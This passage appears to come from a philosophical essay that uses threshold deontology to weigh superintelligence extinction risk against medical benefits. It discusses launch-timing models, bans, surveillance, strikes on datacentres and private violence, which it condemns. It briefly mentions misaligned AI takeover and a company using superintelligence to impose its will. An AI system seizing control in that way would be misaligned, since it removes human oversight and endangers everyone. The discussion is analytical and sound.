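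Critics of AI might prefer a simpler precautionary rule that puts avoiding catastrophe ahead of everything else. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* (2021) formalizes the precautionary principle this way, ranking some considerations strictly above others. Such a rule is least helpful when every option might end in catastrophe. If a superintelligence might also prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war that would otherwise destroy humanity, the rule can't justify a decision against building one without some estimate of which danger is greater.

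Smith suggests a way to judge risks without relying entirely on probabilities. On his account, the seriousness of a risk can depend on how abnormal the outcome would be, and an agent may ignore an outcome that is abnormal enough. This works fairly well for driving, where people know what a normal journey is like. Nobody has yet seen a superintelligence launched, so it is unclear what a normal launch would be like and whether disaster would be abnormal.

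## Projected AI benefits measured against possible thresholds

Even if preventing deaths from disease and ageing is the right kind of benefit, premise 3 of the override argument also requires it to be large enough. Nobody can reliably say how dangerous a launch would be, but we can estimate the highest risk of extinction that the expected benefits would justify. Bostrom has done this for a decision-maker who recognises no constraints, and so have two economists. Bostrom's simplest answer is about 97%, and the economists' is 0.28%.

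### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

Bostrom uses his averages of 40 remaining years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it to compare launching immediately with never launching. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x)·1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing proved impossible to reverse, the limit would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good.

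Bostrom labels these limits "Acceptable AI-risk" in his tables, but he has since denied that the model shows that a 97% risk is acceptable. He meant only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level. He agrees that the simple model leaves out a lot, including how gains and losses are distributed.

That omission matters to a deontologist. Bostrom says in a footnote that x can also stand for the expected fraction of the population killed. So if a launch were certain to kill 96 of every 100 people and give the other four 1,400 years each, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, and the launch would pass. Bostrom has said that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the totals were the same. A threshold deontologist would agree, but could not explain the difference by adding up life-years.

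Häggström's broader complaint is that most people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves. He cares about future generations, for instance, and Bostrom's calculation gives that no weight.

### Discounting, diminishing value and waiting

Bostrom's later models are less favourable to an immediate launch. If people care 3% less about each successive year, his formula puts the limit at about 44% instead of 97%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to about 72%. When he also assumes that extra years lose value as a life gets longer, launching at once is still better than never launching if the risk is 50%, but not if it is 80%.

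The choice also changes if researchers can make AI safer over time. Bostrom supposes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at a constant rate of 2.5% a year. Waiting another year is then worthwhile as long as the safer launch is expected to save more lives than the delay loses. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after eight months for a starting risk of 20%, and after about nine years for a starting risk of 50%.

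In both cases, the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to about 19%. His formula implies that the best risk to launch at is

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch and r is the rate at which the risk falls. The starting risk doesn't appear, so it affects only how long people have to wait. Faster progress makes it worth holding out for a safer launch. If the risk halved every year, the best risk to launch at would be about 3%. Very slow progress favours launching early, because waiting achieves so little. But discounting can reverse this. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best policy changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years when Bostrom adds the 3% discount.

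The case for launching within months depends heavily on assuming a constant death rate of 2.5%, which makes waiting look worse than it is. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but in a population of eight billion it would mean 200 million deaths a year, roughly three times the real number of about 62 million, or 0.78%. If we put 0.78% into the same formula, with a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about 11 years, when the risk is about 6%, instead of after eight months. The right answer is probably a little less than 11 years, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older.

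### A planner who values consumption

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner who chooses on behalf of humanity. Without an AI takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year. With one, it might grow by 30% a year because slow human decisions would no longer hold it back. But the AI might also have the wrong goals and kill everyone immediately. The benefit of taking the risk is higher consumption rather than longer life.

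The answer depends almost entirely on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The economists use a standard formula for the value of consuming an amount C:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

The higher θ is, the faster value levels off as consumption grows. When θ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value. When θ is above 1, value has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1). With a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts a risk of immediate extinction of up to 45% if θ is 1, but only 0.28% if θ is 1.5 and about 0.001% if θ is 2. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, because most studies of people's attitudes to risk put θ above 1. They warn that θ, which describes how individuals spread their spending over time, may be a poor guide to how much existential risk humanity should accept.

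The figure of 0.28% also depends on how good life is already. The published results for all three values of θ imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would have no value. With θ at 1.5, this puts people so close to the ceiling on wellbeing that even enormous wealth could hardly improve their lives. If today's consumption were only 100 times the level at which life has no value, the same formula would allow a risk of about 6%, which is about twenty times the published figure but still far below 97%.

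The two models reach different conclusions mainly because they include different benefits. Growiec and Prettner accept that the gamble would look better if AI also cured diseases, and Bostrom cites work by the economist Charles Jones in which lower mortality greatly increases the risk worth taking. So premise 3 depends mostly on AI's medical benefits. If superintelligence only made people richer, even someone who recognised no moral constraints might have good reason to reject a 10% risk of extinction.

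### Current estimates of the risk

In September 2026, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic said there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans in the next decade (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. This is a fair description of how people arrive at the estimates, so they vary widely. Growiec and Prettner list estimates from below 0.01% (the AI scientist Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Yudkowsky), including 0.38% from superforecasters, who are people with strong records of predicting events, and 50% from Geoffrey Hinton.

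In the lecture that Wells quotes, Paul Christiano warned of a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years, not of extinction. Bostrom concludes, optimistically, that people could tolerate an even higher chance of building a misaligned system, since it might not kill everyone. But survivors might live in conditions worse than death, so it is unclear whether counting takeovers separately from extinction would help the case for launching.

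Many published estimates are also too low for testing the override argument, because they include the chance that nobody builds the dangerous system at all. A developer needs to know the risk if the system is built. Growiec and Prettner show how much this can matter by breaking the probability of doom into four parts:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that its goals start out right but it can't correct them later. To reproduce the superforecasters' 0.38%, the economists set p₁ at 20% and the other three at 10%. These are the economists' own illustrative numbers, not the forecasters'. With them, the risk once transformative AI arrives is 1.9%, five times the overall 0.38%.

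### Adding a constraint

Neither model contains a constraint, so the following calculations add one with the multiplier k. The calculations are illustrative, and neither Bostrom nor the economists propose them. They also rely on expected values, so they have all the problems of the expected-lives test.

Suppose that a successful launch would save all eight billion people from dying of disease or old age, and that a failed launch would kill them all. The launch passes a "lives test" if the expected number saved is more than k times the expected number killed. Since the same number of people are at stake either way, 1 − x must be greater than kx, where x is the risk of failure, so the risk must be below 1/(1 + k).

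A "life-years test" counts years instead. Success would give each person 1,360 extra years and failure would take away 40, so the gain is 34 times the loss. The risk must then be below 34/(34 + k), which is Bostrom's 97% when k is 1.

A "one-year test" compares launching now with launching a year from now. Launching now would save about 62 million people, or 0.78% of the population, who would otherwise die during the wait. If launching now also raises the risk of killing everyone, the increase must be below 0.78%/k.

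| Multiplier (k) | Lives test: highest total risk | Life-years test: highest total risk | One-year test: highest added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 97% | 0.78% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 77% | 0.078% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 25% | 0.0078% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.00078% |

A launch with a 10% risk of extinction passes the lives test only if k is below 9, and one with a 25% risk only if k is below 3. Threshold deontologists usually have much larger multipliers in mind for killing an innocent person, such as Nagel's example of fifty. However, a lower multiplier may be appropriate here because extinction would be a side effect and the people at risk would also be those who could benefit. With a multiplier of five, as in the trolley case, the limit on extinction risk would be 17%, although developers would be creating a threat rather than redirecting one.

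If the threshold only added 999 deaths to the harm, the lives test would still permit any risk up to about 50%.

### Why the tests disagree

The life-years test is more permissive than the lives test because it gives saving one person 34 times the weight of killing one. This is equivalent to dividing k by 34, so a multiplier of 1,000 applied to years is no stricter than a multiplier of about 29 applied to lives. Whether a project with a 10% risk passes may therefore depend on whether the ninth century of a person's life counts as much as the first, which is a weak basis for endangering anyone.

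The one-year test is much stricter because it compares launching superintelligence now with launching it next year, rather than with never launching it. If nobody ever launches it, everyone alive today will eventually die without its help, but a launch next year would come too late only for the 0.78% who die before then. Only those people count toward the benefit of launching now.

Under the necessity condition, developers have to measure the benefit against the best acceptable alternative. They can therefore use the lives test only if the only acceptable alternative is never launching. As long as they could launch more safely a little later, the one-year test applies. If the risk is 10% today and would be 9% in a year, launching now adds one percentage point, or 80 million expected deaths, to save at most 62 million people. Launching now fails the test even when k is 1, so a consequentialist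 who simply counted lives should wait too. If the risk were 1% and would fall to 0.9%, launching now would add eight million expected deaths. It would pass when k was 1 but fail when k was 10.

Even the one-year test may favor an early launch too much, because it treats 62 million separate deaths as equivalent to a 0.78% chance of everyone dying together. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that people who aren't purely selfish can partly protect themselves against their own deaths by having children, but that this doesn't protect them against extinction.

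### Whether slower development would be safer

Bostrom's own work gives reasons to doubt Premise 4, which claims that there is no acceptable and safer way to get the benefits. In a more detailed model, he assumes that safety research speeds up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help them. In one version, the risk starts at 20% and falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best policy in that version is to pause for about 1.3 years. Some delay is best in seven of the eight versions he tries with a 20% starting risk.

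On the assumed rates, such a pause would cut the risk from 20% to about 10.5%. That would prevent about 760 million expected deaths, while roughly 80 million people would die during the wait. Launching immediately would therefore be wrong on these numbers even if there were no constraint. The rates are guesses, and safety research might go much worse. But a developer who used that possibility to justify launching immediately would also have less reason to trust the system.

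Testing could also help, but only to a limited extent. In another of Bostrom's models, a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test nine times out of ten, so tests can identify very dangerous systems but can't easily distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one version of the model, testing reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and delays launch by a year and a half. In another, good results bring the average launch forward by two years and slightly increase the risk. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if developers are willing to act on the results.

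Developers could also spend more on safety. Even when θ is 1, Growiec and Prettner's hypothetical planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Actual spending is close to zero by comparison. The 87.5% figure isn't a realistic spending target, and the calculation assumes that money could buy complete safety. Still, a company that has hardly tried to buy more safety can't justifiably claim that no safer route exists.

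Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. This is evidence that many people who understand the technology, and not only campaigners, think the present speed is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would work.

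### Whether medical AI would be enough

If the main benefit is medical, developers might be able to provide much of it with narrower systems that design drugs or study ageing but can't take over. Bostrom thinks that systems short of superintelligence are unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. These delays are a good reason not to expect rapid results from medical AI, but they would also reduce a superintelligence's advantage, since its drugs would presumably need trials too, unless people trusted it enough to skip them.

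Even partial success would make delay less harmful. Bostrom suggests that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because most people could expect to survive until then. The wait would harm them no more than a ten-year wait would now. If medicine reduced deaths to a tenth of their present number, 6.2 million people would die during a year's delay instead of 62 million, and the limits in the one-year test would all be ten times lower.

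Bostrom thinks such breakthroughs are more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. If superintelligence could arrive within a few years, medical AI probably can't replace it for people who are already dying. But medical AI might secure a large part of the benefit for the young, who make up most of those at risk. A defender of premise 4 would have to show that it couldn't. Bostrom doesn't try to show this in his calculations, which cover what would happen if death rates fell but not how likely they are to fall.

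### A ban lasting decades

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that governments delay superintelligence much longer, possibly for decades, until people have developed proper safeguards. It mentions that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, and it concedes that a ban would give up some of the benefits of AI and create some danger of authoritarian rule.

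During a thirty-year ban, about 1.9 billion people, or 23% of the population, would die at the present rate. If launching superintelligence now could save them all, doing so would be permissible unless it added more than 23%/k to the risk of extinction. Suppose the ban would reduce that risk from 10% to 5%. Someone who recognised no constraint should then prefer to launch now, since this would add 400 million expected deaths but save 1.9 billion people. With a multiplier of ten (k = 10), however, developers would have to wait, because launching now would add five percentage points to the risk and the most it could permissibly add is 2.3.

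This result is uncomfortable for deontologists, who would be letting 1.9 billion people die to avoid 400 million expected killings. Many of those who died waiting would have been glad to take the risk. Deontologists can answer that treating killing as worse than letting die always means accepting some preventable deaths, and that the surgeon who spares the healthy patient accepts them too. But the number of deaths is unusually large here, which gives supporters of a ban a strong reason to make it no longer than necessary.

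### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists many other ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Developers might carry on in secret or move to less scrupulous countries. An exemption for national security might shift development into military laboratories, with less public oversight and more interest in weapons. If states signed an agreement, some might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating and end up in conflict.

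Ending the pause could also be dangerous. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, developers might suddenly be able to build far more powerful systems than before, without having learned from weaker ones. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to accept another when it mattered. A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who can't face the cold water. When the launch date arrived, decision-makers might say "not today", and say it again at each new date. Enforcing a permanent ban could also require controls that made governments more totalitarian.

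Waiting would also leave people exposed to dangers that superintelligence might prevent, such as engineered pandemics. On the available estimates, this matters much less than ordinary deaths. Growiec and Prettner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has about a one-in-six chance of dying out by 2100, with about ten percentage points of that coming from AI. The other risks make up the remaining seven points or so, which is less than 0.1% a year, or about seven million expected deaths a year, compared with 62 million from ordinary causes. Superintelligence might not remove all of this danger.

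Bostrom lists ways a pause could fail but doesn't say how likely they are. He also mentions possible good effects, such as more money for safety research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-year pause has a 60% chance of lowering a 10% risk to 5%, a 20% chance of changing nothing and a 20% chance of raising the risk to 15%. On average it would reduce the risk by two percentage points and prevent 160 million expected deaths, so it would be worth trying despite the 62 million people who would die in the meantime. If success and harm each had a 40% chance, the average reduction would be zero, and people would die during the pause without any expected benefit. To rule out a pause, its opponents would therefore have to show more than that it could fail. They would have to show that failure was too likely or would be too harmful.

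The dangers also differ between kinds of pause. Bostrom most favours one in which the leading company uses up its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but leads are currently only a few months long. If two countries are level, he suggests they could agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest computing centres are idle. These options avoid many of the problems of a permanent worldwide ban, and a developer who appeals to premise 4 has to explain why they wouldn't work either.

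Waiting stops being safer if the risk stops falling. Another year's delay would then mean 62 million more deaths and achieve nothing, unless medicine was improving in the meantime. The choice would be between launching and never launching, and the lives test would apply. With a multiplier of ten, developers could launch if the remaining risk was below 9.1%, and with a multiplier of 100, only if it was below 1%.

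## Preventing extinction as a reason to break other constraints

In the lives test, extinction counts only as eight billion deaths. If extinction is worse than that, developers may take even less risk than the test allows, and everyone else has a stronger reason to stop them. But it doesn't follow that others may use any means to stop them.

### Whether extinction is worse than eight billion deaths

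Derek Parfit compared peace with two wars, one that kills 99% of the world's people and one that kills everybody. With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill only 80 million more. Parfit nevertheless thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the first war. As Torres (2025) explains in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the second war would also prevent everything good that could have happened afterwards.

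Torres separates going extinct, which may involve pain and early death, from being extinct, when nobody is left to suffer. Torres thinks only going extinct is bad, so on this view the second war is worse than the first only because it kills more people. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian with a person-affecting view, similarly saw nothing bad in everyone freely deciding not to have children, and concluded that we have no duty to keep humanity going. Henry Sidgwick, an earlier utilitarian, had called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

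Elizabeth Finneron-Burns uses Scanlon's contractualism to reach a conclusion like Narveson's. In a passage that Torres quotes, she writes that nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if it had "no involuntary negative impacts on current people's interests". An AI catastrophe would have such impacts on everyone, so on her account it would be wrong, but because of the people it would kill rather than those who would never be born. Her account can also include some losses other than death, since someone who has spent her life on cancer research or on restoring a forest has an interest in other people carrying on the work.

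Those who agree with Parfit often think that the lost future would be astronomically valuable. Torres cites an estimate that the universe could hold at least 10^58 people, most of them living in computer simulations. David Thorstad questions this reasoning in *High risk, low reward*. People who think that extinction would be astronomically bad often also think that it is likely, and a future that will probably end soon isn't worth much. In Thorstad's simplest model, every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, which makes the expected value of the future

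v(1 − r) / r

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% in each century, and 999 if it is 0.1%. If the value of a century grew steadily, so that the tenth was worth ten times as much as the first, the figure for a 20% risk would rise from four to 20, which is still not astronomical.

The future could be worth far more if the risk is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and argues that it isn't well supported. Someone who thinks AI is the main danger might reply that most of the risk would disappear once people learned to control superintelligence. But new technologies could bring new dangers, so it seems unwise to base an argument for drastic action on this prediction.

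### How the extra loss affects the threshold

On a sliding scale, this extra loss would raise the benefit needed to justify risking extinction. Suppose it makes extinction L times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. If the multiplier k applies to the whole loss, a launch passes the lives test only when the risk is below 1/(1 + kL). If each lost century is worth as much as the lives of the eight billion people alive now, losing four centuries would make L equal to five. With a multiplier of ten, the highest permissible risk would then fall from 9.1% to about 2%. With 999 lost centuries, it would fall to about 0.01%.

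This probably overstates the effect. The multiplier represents people's claims not to be killed, and people who will never exist don't have such claims. If an arsonist kills a librarian by burning down a great library, he wrongs the librarian no more than if the building had been a shed. The loss of the books is a separate reason not to burn the library down. If we count the lost future as a separate reason too, without multiplying it, the limit is 1/(k + L), which is 6.7% for four lost centuries and about 0.1% for 999.

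If the future could contain 10^58 people, the limit would be practically zero on either formula, and no benefit to people now alive could justify a launch. Accepting this comes close to fanaticism. The only comparably large benefit would be a reduction in some other risk of extinction.

The reverse argument doesn't depend on Parfit being right about the future. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which is enough to justify a great deal of coercion if it would prevent them. Opponents of superintelligence therefore need to show only that the danger is real, that their proposal would reduce it, and that no milder measure would be enough.

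### Supreme emergencies

The best-known account of when a disaster justifies breaking a moral constraint comes from the ethics of war. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer argued, with some hesitation, that Britain could justifiably bomb German cities early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed close. Armies may not normally attack civilians, but Walzer made an exception for a "supreme emergency", in which the danger is imminent and extreme. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* gives a narrower reading, on which the state must be a victim of aggression and on the point of defeat, and defeat must threaten something like mass violations of human rights.

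Alex Bellamy argues in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* that Walzer's supreme emergency exception contradicts his own deontology and is a concession to utilitarianism. Anyone who accepts thresholds will find this objection unpersuasive, because an exception for extreme cases leaves the rule intact in all others. Walzer's conditions are useful because they are stricter than a simple count of lives.

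Human extinction is extreme enough, but whether it is imminent is harder to say. If Paul Christiano is right that the chance of an AI takeover within a year is nearer to 10% than to 1%, the danger is imminent in the ordinary sense, though many other experts would disagree with his estimate. Imminence seems to matter mainly as evidence that there is no time to try anything else. The last chance to prevent a disaster can come well before the disaster, so someone who sees a dam cracking shouldn't have to wait for the flood before acting.

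Walzer himself relaxed the requirement when he discussed which states may strike first, replacing imminent attack with "sufficient threat". This combines a manifest intent to injure, active preparation, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. AI companies are preparing, and waiting could be dangerous if the technology spreads, but they don't intend to injure anybody. That counts heavily against using lethal force on them, but not against a law, since governments regulate careless people as well as malicious ones.

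### Legal bans and pauses

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office compares these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

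The comparison suggests that such a ban breaks no constraint. If developers have no right to expose everyone to a serious risk of death, a government that stops them takes away nothing they were entitled to. Regulation could be justified even if premise 1 of the override argument is false, since states already regulate dangerous materials without appealing to a catastrophe. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further, arguing in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states have a legal duty to regulate AI. They base this on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying measures against irreversible harm.

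A defender of superintelligence could object that a ban would hold back developers who might have cured sick people. Holding back a lifeguard seems worse than merely failing to rescue a drowning man. This is a serious objection, but it depends on whether the rescue would endanger others. The police may stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd, even if the patient inside then dies, because the patient had no claim to a rescue that endangered the people in the street. The objection is much stronger against a law that also stops safe medical research.

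For this reason, the definition of superintelligence matters morally as well as legally. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Read literally, that definition might cover systems already on sale. The danger of extinction can justify banning systems that might cause it, but not useful systems that couldn't.

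In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders admitted that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). This is a good argument for a pause but a weaker one for a permanent ban, which would not be safe for the people who would go on dying every year when they might have been cured. A ban that ended when researchers could show that superintelligence was safe would fit the necessity condition better.

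In the same speech, Sanders called AI a national emergency. As Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, only the president can formally declare one, so the speech changed no law. The bill has been stuck in committee since September, and Sanders plans to bring it back in January. The slow legislative route has a moral advantage because legislators can examine the evidence, narrow the definition and repeal the law if the fears prove groundless. Emergency powers would let one person act on a claim of imminent disaster before others had checked it. Supporters of a ban don't need those powers if the ban is ordinary regulation.

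The hardest objection to a national ban is that it might achieve little if it never spread abroad. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar's bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but it might not secure them.

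### Watching chips and researchers

A worldwide ban would require states to check for cheating. Under *An International Agreement*, a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips with help from intelligence agencies and electricity records. It would forbid anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (an advanced AI chip) outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Inspecting a large computing centre seems no more of an infringement than inspecting a nuclear plant or a restaurant kitchen.

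The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and would enforce the ban through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. *An International Agreement* estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and it favours non-invasive methods. Still, a government could watch a scientist because of what she knows, even if she has done nothing wrong. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how inspectors might do this work but leaves open which research should count as restricted. Governments would have to settle that first, since researchers can't obey a ban without knowing what it covers.

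Reading such people's private messages would break a constraint, and its supporters would have to show that it was necessary. Their one good argument is that restricting a few thousand researchers could spare billions of people from much worse surveillance. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If 16 chips are the right limit today, the limit would have to fall to about five after a year and to less than one after three years. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which *An International Agreement* calls morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. But this argument supports narrow restrictions on publishing and funding more clearly than it supports spying on anyone who might find a better algorithm.

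Governments could also keep such powers for other purposes. *An International Agreement* replies that the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. It suggests limiting the danger by dividing control among several states, defining powers narrowly and making their use public. This reply gives a reason to accept some risk of abuse, but not to accept surveillance without those limits. A state that refused the limits would show that it wanted more power than the emergency required.

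### Force between states

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) supports a treaty that would gather specialised AI chips into a limited number of datacentres under international supervision, and accepts that enforcing it might require military force. If a country such as North Korea built a secret datacentre, Yudkowsky thinks other states should try diplomacy first and, if that failed, destroy the datacentre with conventional weapons, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. He thinks states should say this clearly in advance, because governments are less likely to defy a threat they understand.

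Unlike a fine, an air strike on a datacentre would break a constraint. It could kill guards, technicians and neighbours, most of whom would have had no say in the project, and the country might never have signed the treaty. The attackers would therefore need a threshold to justify the strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills 100 million people, which is about one million expected deaths. If the strike removed a 10% risk of extinction, it would save 800 expected lives for each one it took, and would be permissible under most multipliers that philosophers have suggested. If the datacentre carried a risk of only 0.1%, the ratio would be eight, and the strike would be impermissible under a multiplier of ten.

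The states would have to make this judgement about a secret project on poor evidence, and they would be strongly tempted to exaggerate the threat a rival's laboratory posed to humanity. They should have to meet the same standard of evidence as developers. A strike would also have to destroy something the builders couldn't quickly replace. These conditions could be met after a broad agreement had made secret datacentres rare and conspicuous, but hardly today, when several countries are openly building datacentres and there is no ban to enforce.

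### Private violence

In spring 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Critics of the movement against superintelligence said the attack followed from the movement's beliefs. Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology* asks when people who expect extinction and judge actions by their expected consequences would regard peaceful politics as a moral failure. It also notes that prominent figures in the movement condemned the violence. PauseAI, a campaign group whose online forum the suspect had joined, said violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for".

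The charge matters for threshold deontology because anyone confident enough in their own guesses could make almost any attack pass the expected-lives test. But a threshold deontologist has several reasons to reject private violence that don't depend on the exact number of lives at stake.

One argument against violence is that it would not prevent the disaster. Yudkowsky observes that if a chief executive decided to stop, the company would replace him, and that if a government ruined one company, others would buy its chips. Stopping 5% of AI research would at most slightly delay a system that could kill everyone, rather than save 5% of humanity. Violence can also discredit the people trying to pass laws, though the evidence for this is modest. In the comments on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, one reader cites a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments in which people read about protests. Nonviolent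 protests made readers more favourable to the cause, while violent ones had no significant effect. Another reader objects that such experiments miss the power of violence to intimidate. But intimidating a few people in one country would not produce a worldwide agreement.

Violence also fails the necessity condition while people can still campaign, vote, sue and legislate. Anne Schwenkenbecher takes the unusual view that a supreme emergency could justify terrorism against innocent people to avert a disaster such as genocide, but only if the terrorism is a last resort, it is proportionate and someone publicly declares the emergency. A secret attack on an executive's home meets none of these conditions.

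Some readers found it disturbing that Yudkowsky spent so long arguing that violence wouldn't work, as though it would be fine if it did. When people asked him about this on Twitter, he denied saying that and linked to an essay against the idea that ends justify means. A deontologist can say more clearly that attacking someone in his home is wrong because of what it does to him and his family, and that the fact that it wouldn't work only removes a possible excuse. Even if violence looked effective, a person acting alone would be relying on his own estimate of the danger, with nobody to correct him, and feeling sure of that estimate wouldn't be evidence that it was right.

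Yudkowsky's main distinction is between lawful force, which people can predict and avoid, and violence that might come from anyone. Under his treaty, Altman would have nothing to fear as long as he didn't try to build a superintelligence. Laws can be unjust, and Yudkowsky grants in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* that whether force is lawful doesn't always determine whether it is right. But people can avoid harm when force is predictable, so a government can prevent far more danger while hurting far fewer people.

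### AI as protection from other dangers

Developers can also appeal to the risk of extinction. Bostrom argues that no option is risk-free, because humanity would face other dangers without superintelligence, and new technologies will probably increase them. A well-behaved superintelligence could help states avoid war and counter new bioweapons. If so, building one might prevent extinction.

The possibility that superintelligence would prevent extinction is the best available reply to people who think the lost future makes any risk unacceptable, because that future could also be lost without a launch. On Toby Ord's estimates, dangers other than AI make up about seven percentage points of the risk by 2100. If superintelligence would remove them all, launching it would lower the total risk of extinction only if the launch itself carried a risk below 7%. Counting only people now alive, a multiplier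 of ten would reduce that limit to 0.7%. But if the lost future matters far more than their deaths, and the multiplier doesn't apply to it, the limit rises back towards 7%. Parfit's view therefore makes it much harder to justify risking extinction for medical benefits, but easier to justify risking it to prevent extinction from other causes.

The argument is much weaker as a reason to hurry, because those dangers add less than 0.1% a year. If a year's delay lowered the risk from superintelligence by even one percentage point, it would prevent at least ten times as much extinction risk as it allowed. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed even very long delays could be best from an impersonal standpoint if they made extinction less likely. AI may also add to the dangers it is supposed to remove. Sanders's office warns that people could use it to develop bioweapons that might kill tens of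 millions.

### "Someone worse will build it"

A second argument for developers is that if a careful company doesn't build superintelligence, a reckless one will. According to *An International Agreement*, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

At first sight, a constraint rules this out. As D'Alessandro (2024) notes in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, deontologists usually hold that a constraint governs each person's own acts and doesn't require her to minimise wrongdoing overall. A surgeon can't justify taking a healthy patient's organs by saying that a clumsier surgeon would otherwise take them. By the same reasoning, a company may not endanger everyone merely to stop another company from doing so.

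D'Alessandro mentions one way to soften this. On Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant, someone may lie to a would-be murderer to keep him from using her honesty as a tool for his crime. But her lie is aimed at the murderer, whereas a company that launches a dangerous system endangers billions of people who have done nothing wrong.

A threshold deontologist can allow the careful company to act if it prevents enough harm. Suppose the reckless company would impose a 20% risk of extinction, and the careful one would impose a 10% risk but be certain to stop its rival from launching. The careful company would prevent 1.6 billion expected deaths and cause 800 million, a ratio of two to one. With a multiplier of ten, its risk would have to be below 2%, a tenth of its rival's. If it had only a 50% chance of stopping the rival, its risk would have to be below 1%.

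This may be too strict, because the action would endanger the same people it would protect. Suppose that a drunk man is about to drive a bus down a mountain road, and a sober passenger who has never driven a bus takes the wheel from him. She imposes a risk on everyone on board, but each of them is safer than with him driving, and nobody bears the risk for someone else's sake. She seems to be allowed to drive even if she is only twice as safe as he is. The multiplier is meant to protect people from being sacrificed for others, so there is much less reason to apply it here.

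The bus case works because there is only one steering wheel, so taking it stops the other person from driving. A careful AI company that enters the race doesn't stop its reckless rival from launching. If both companies launched, with independent risks of 10% and 20%, the chance of extinction would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, compared with 20% if the reckless company launched alone. To make people safer, the careful company would have to stop its rival, perhaps by using its superintelligence. That would be a private company imposing its will on the world by force, which would need a far better justification than having built superintelligence first.

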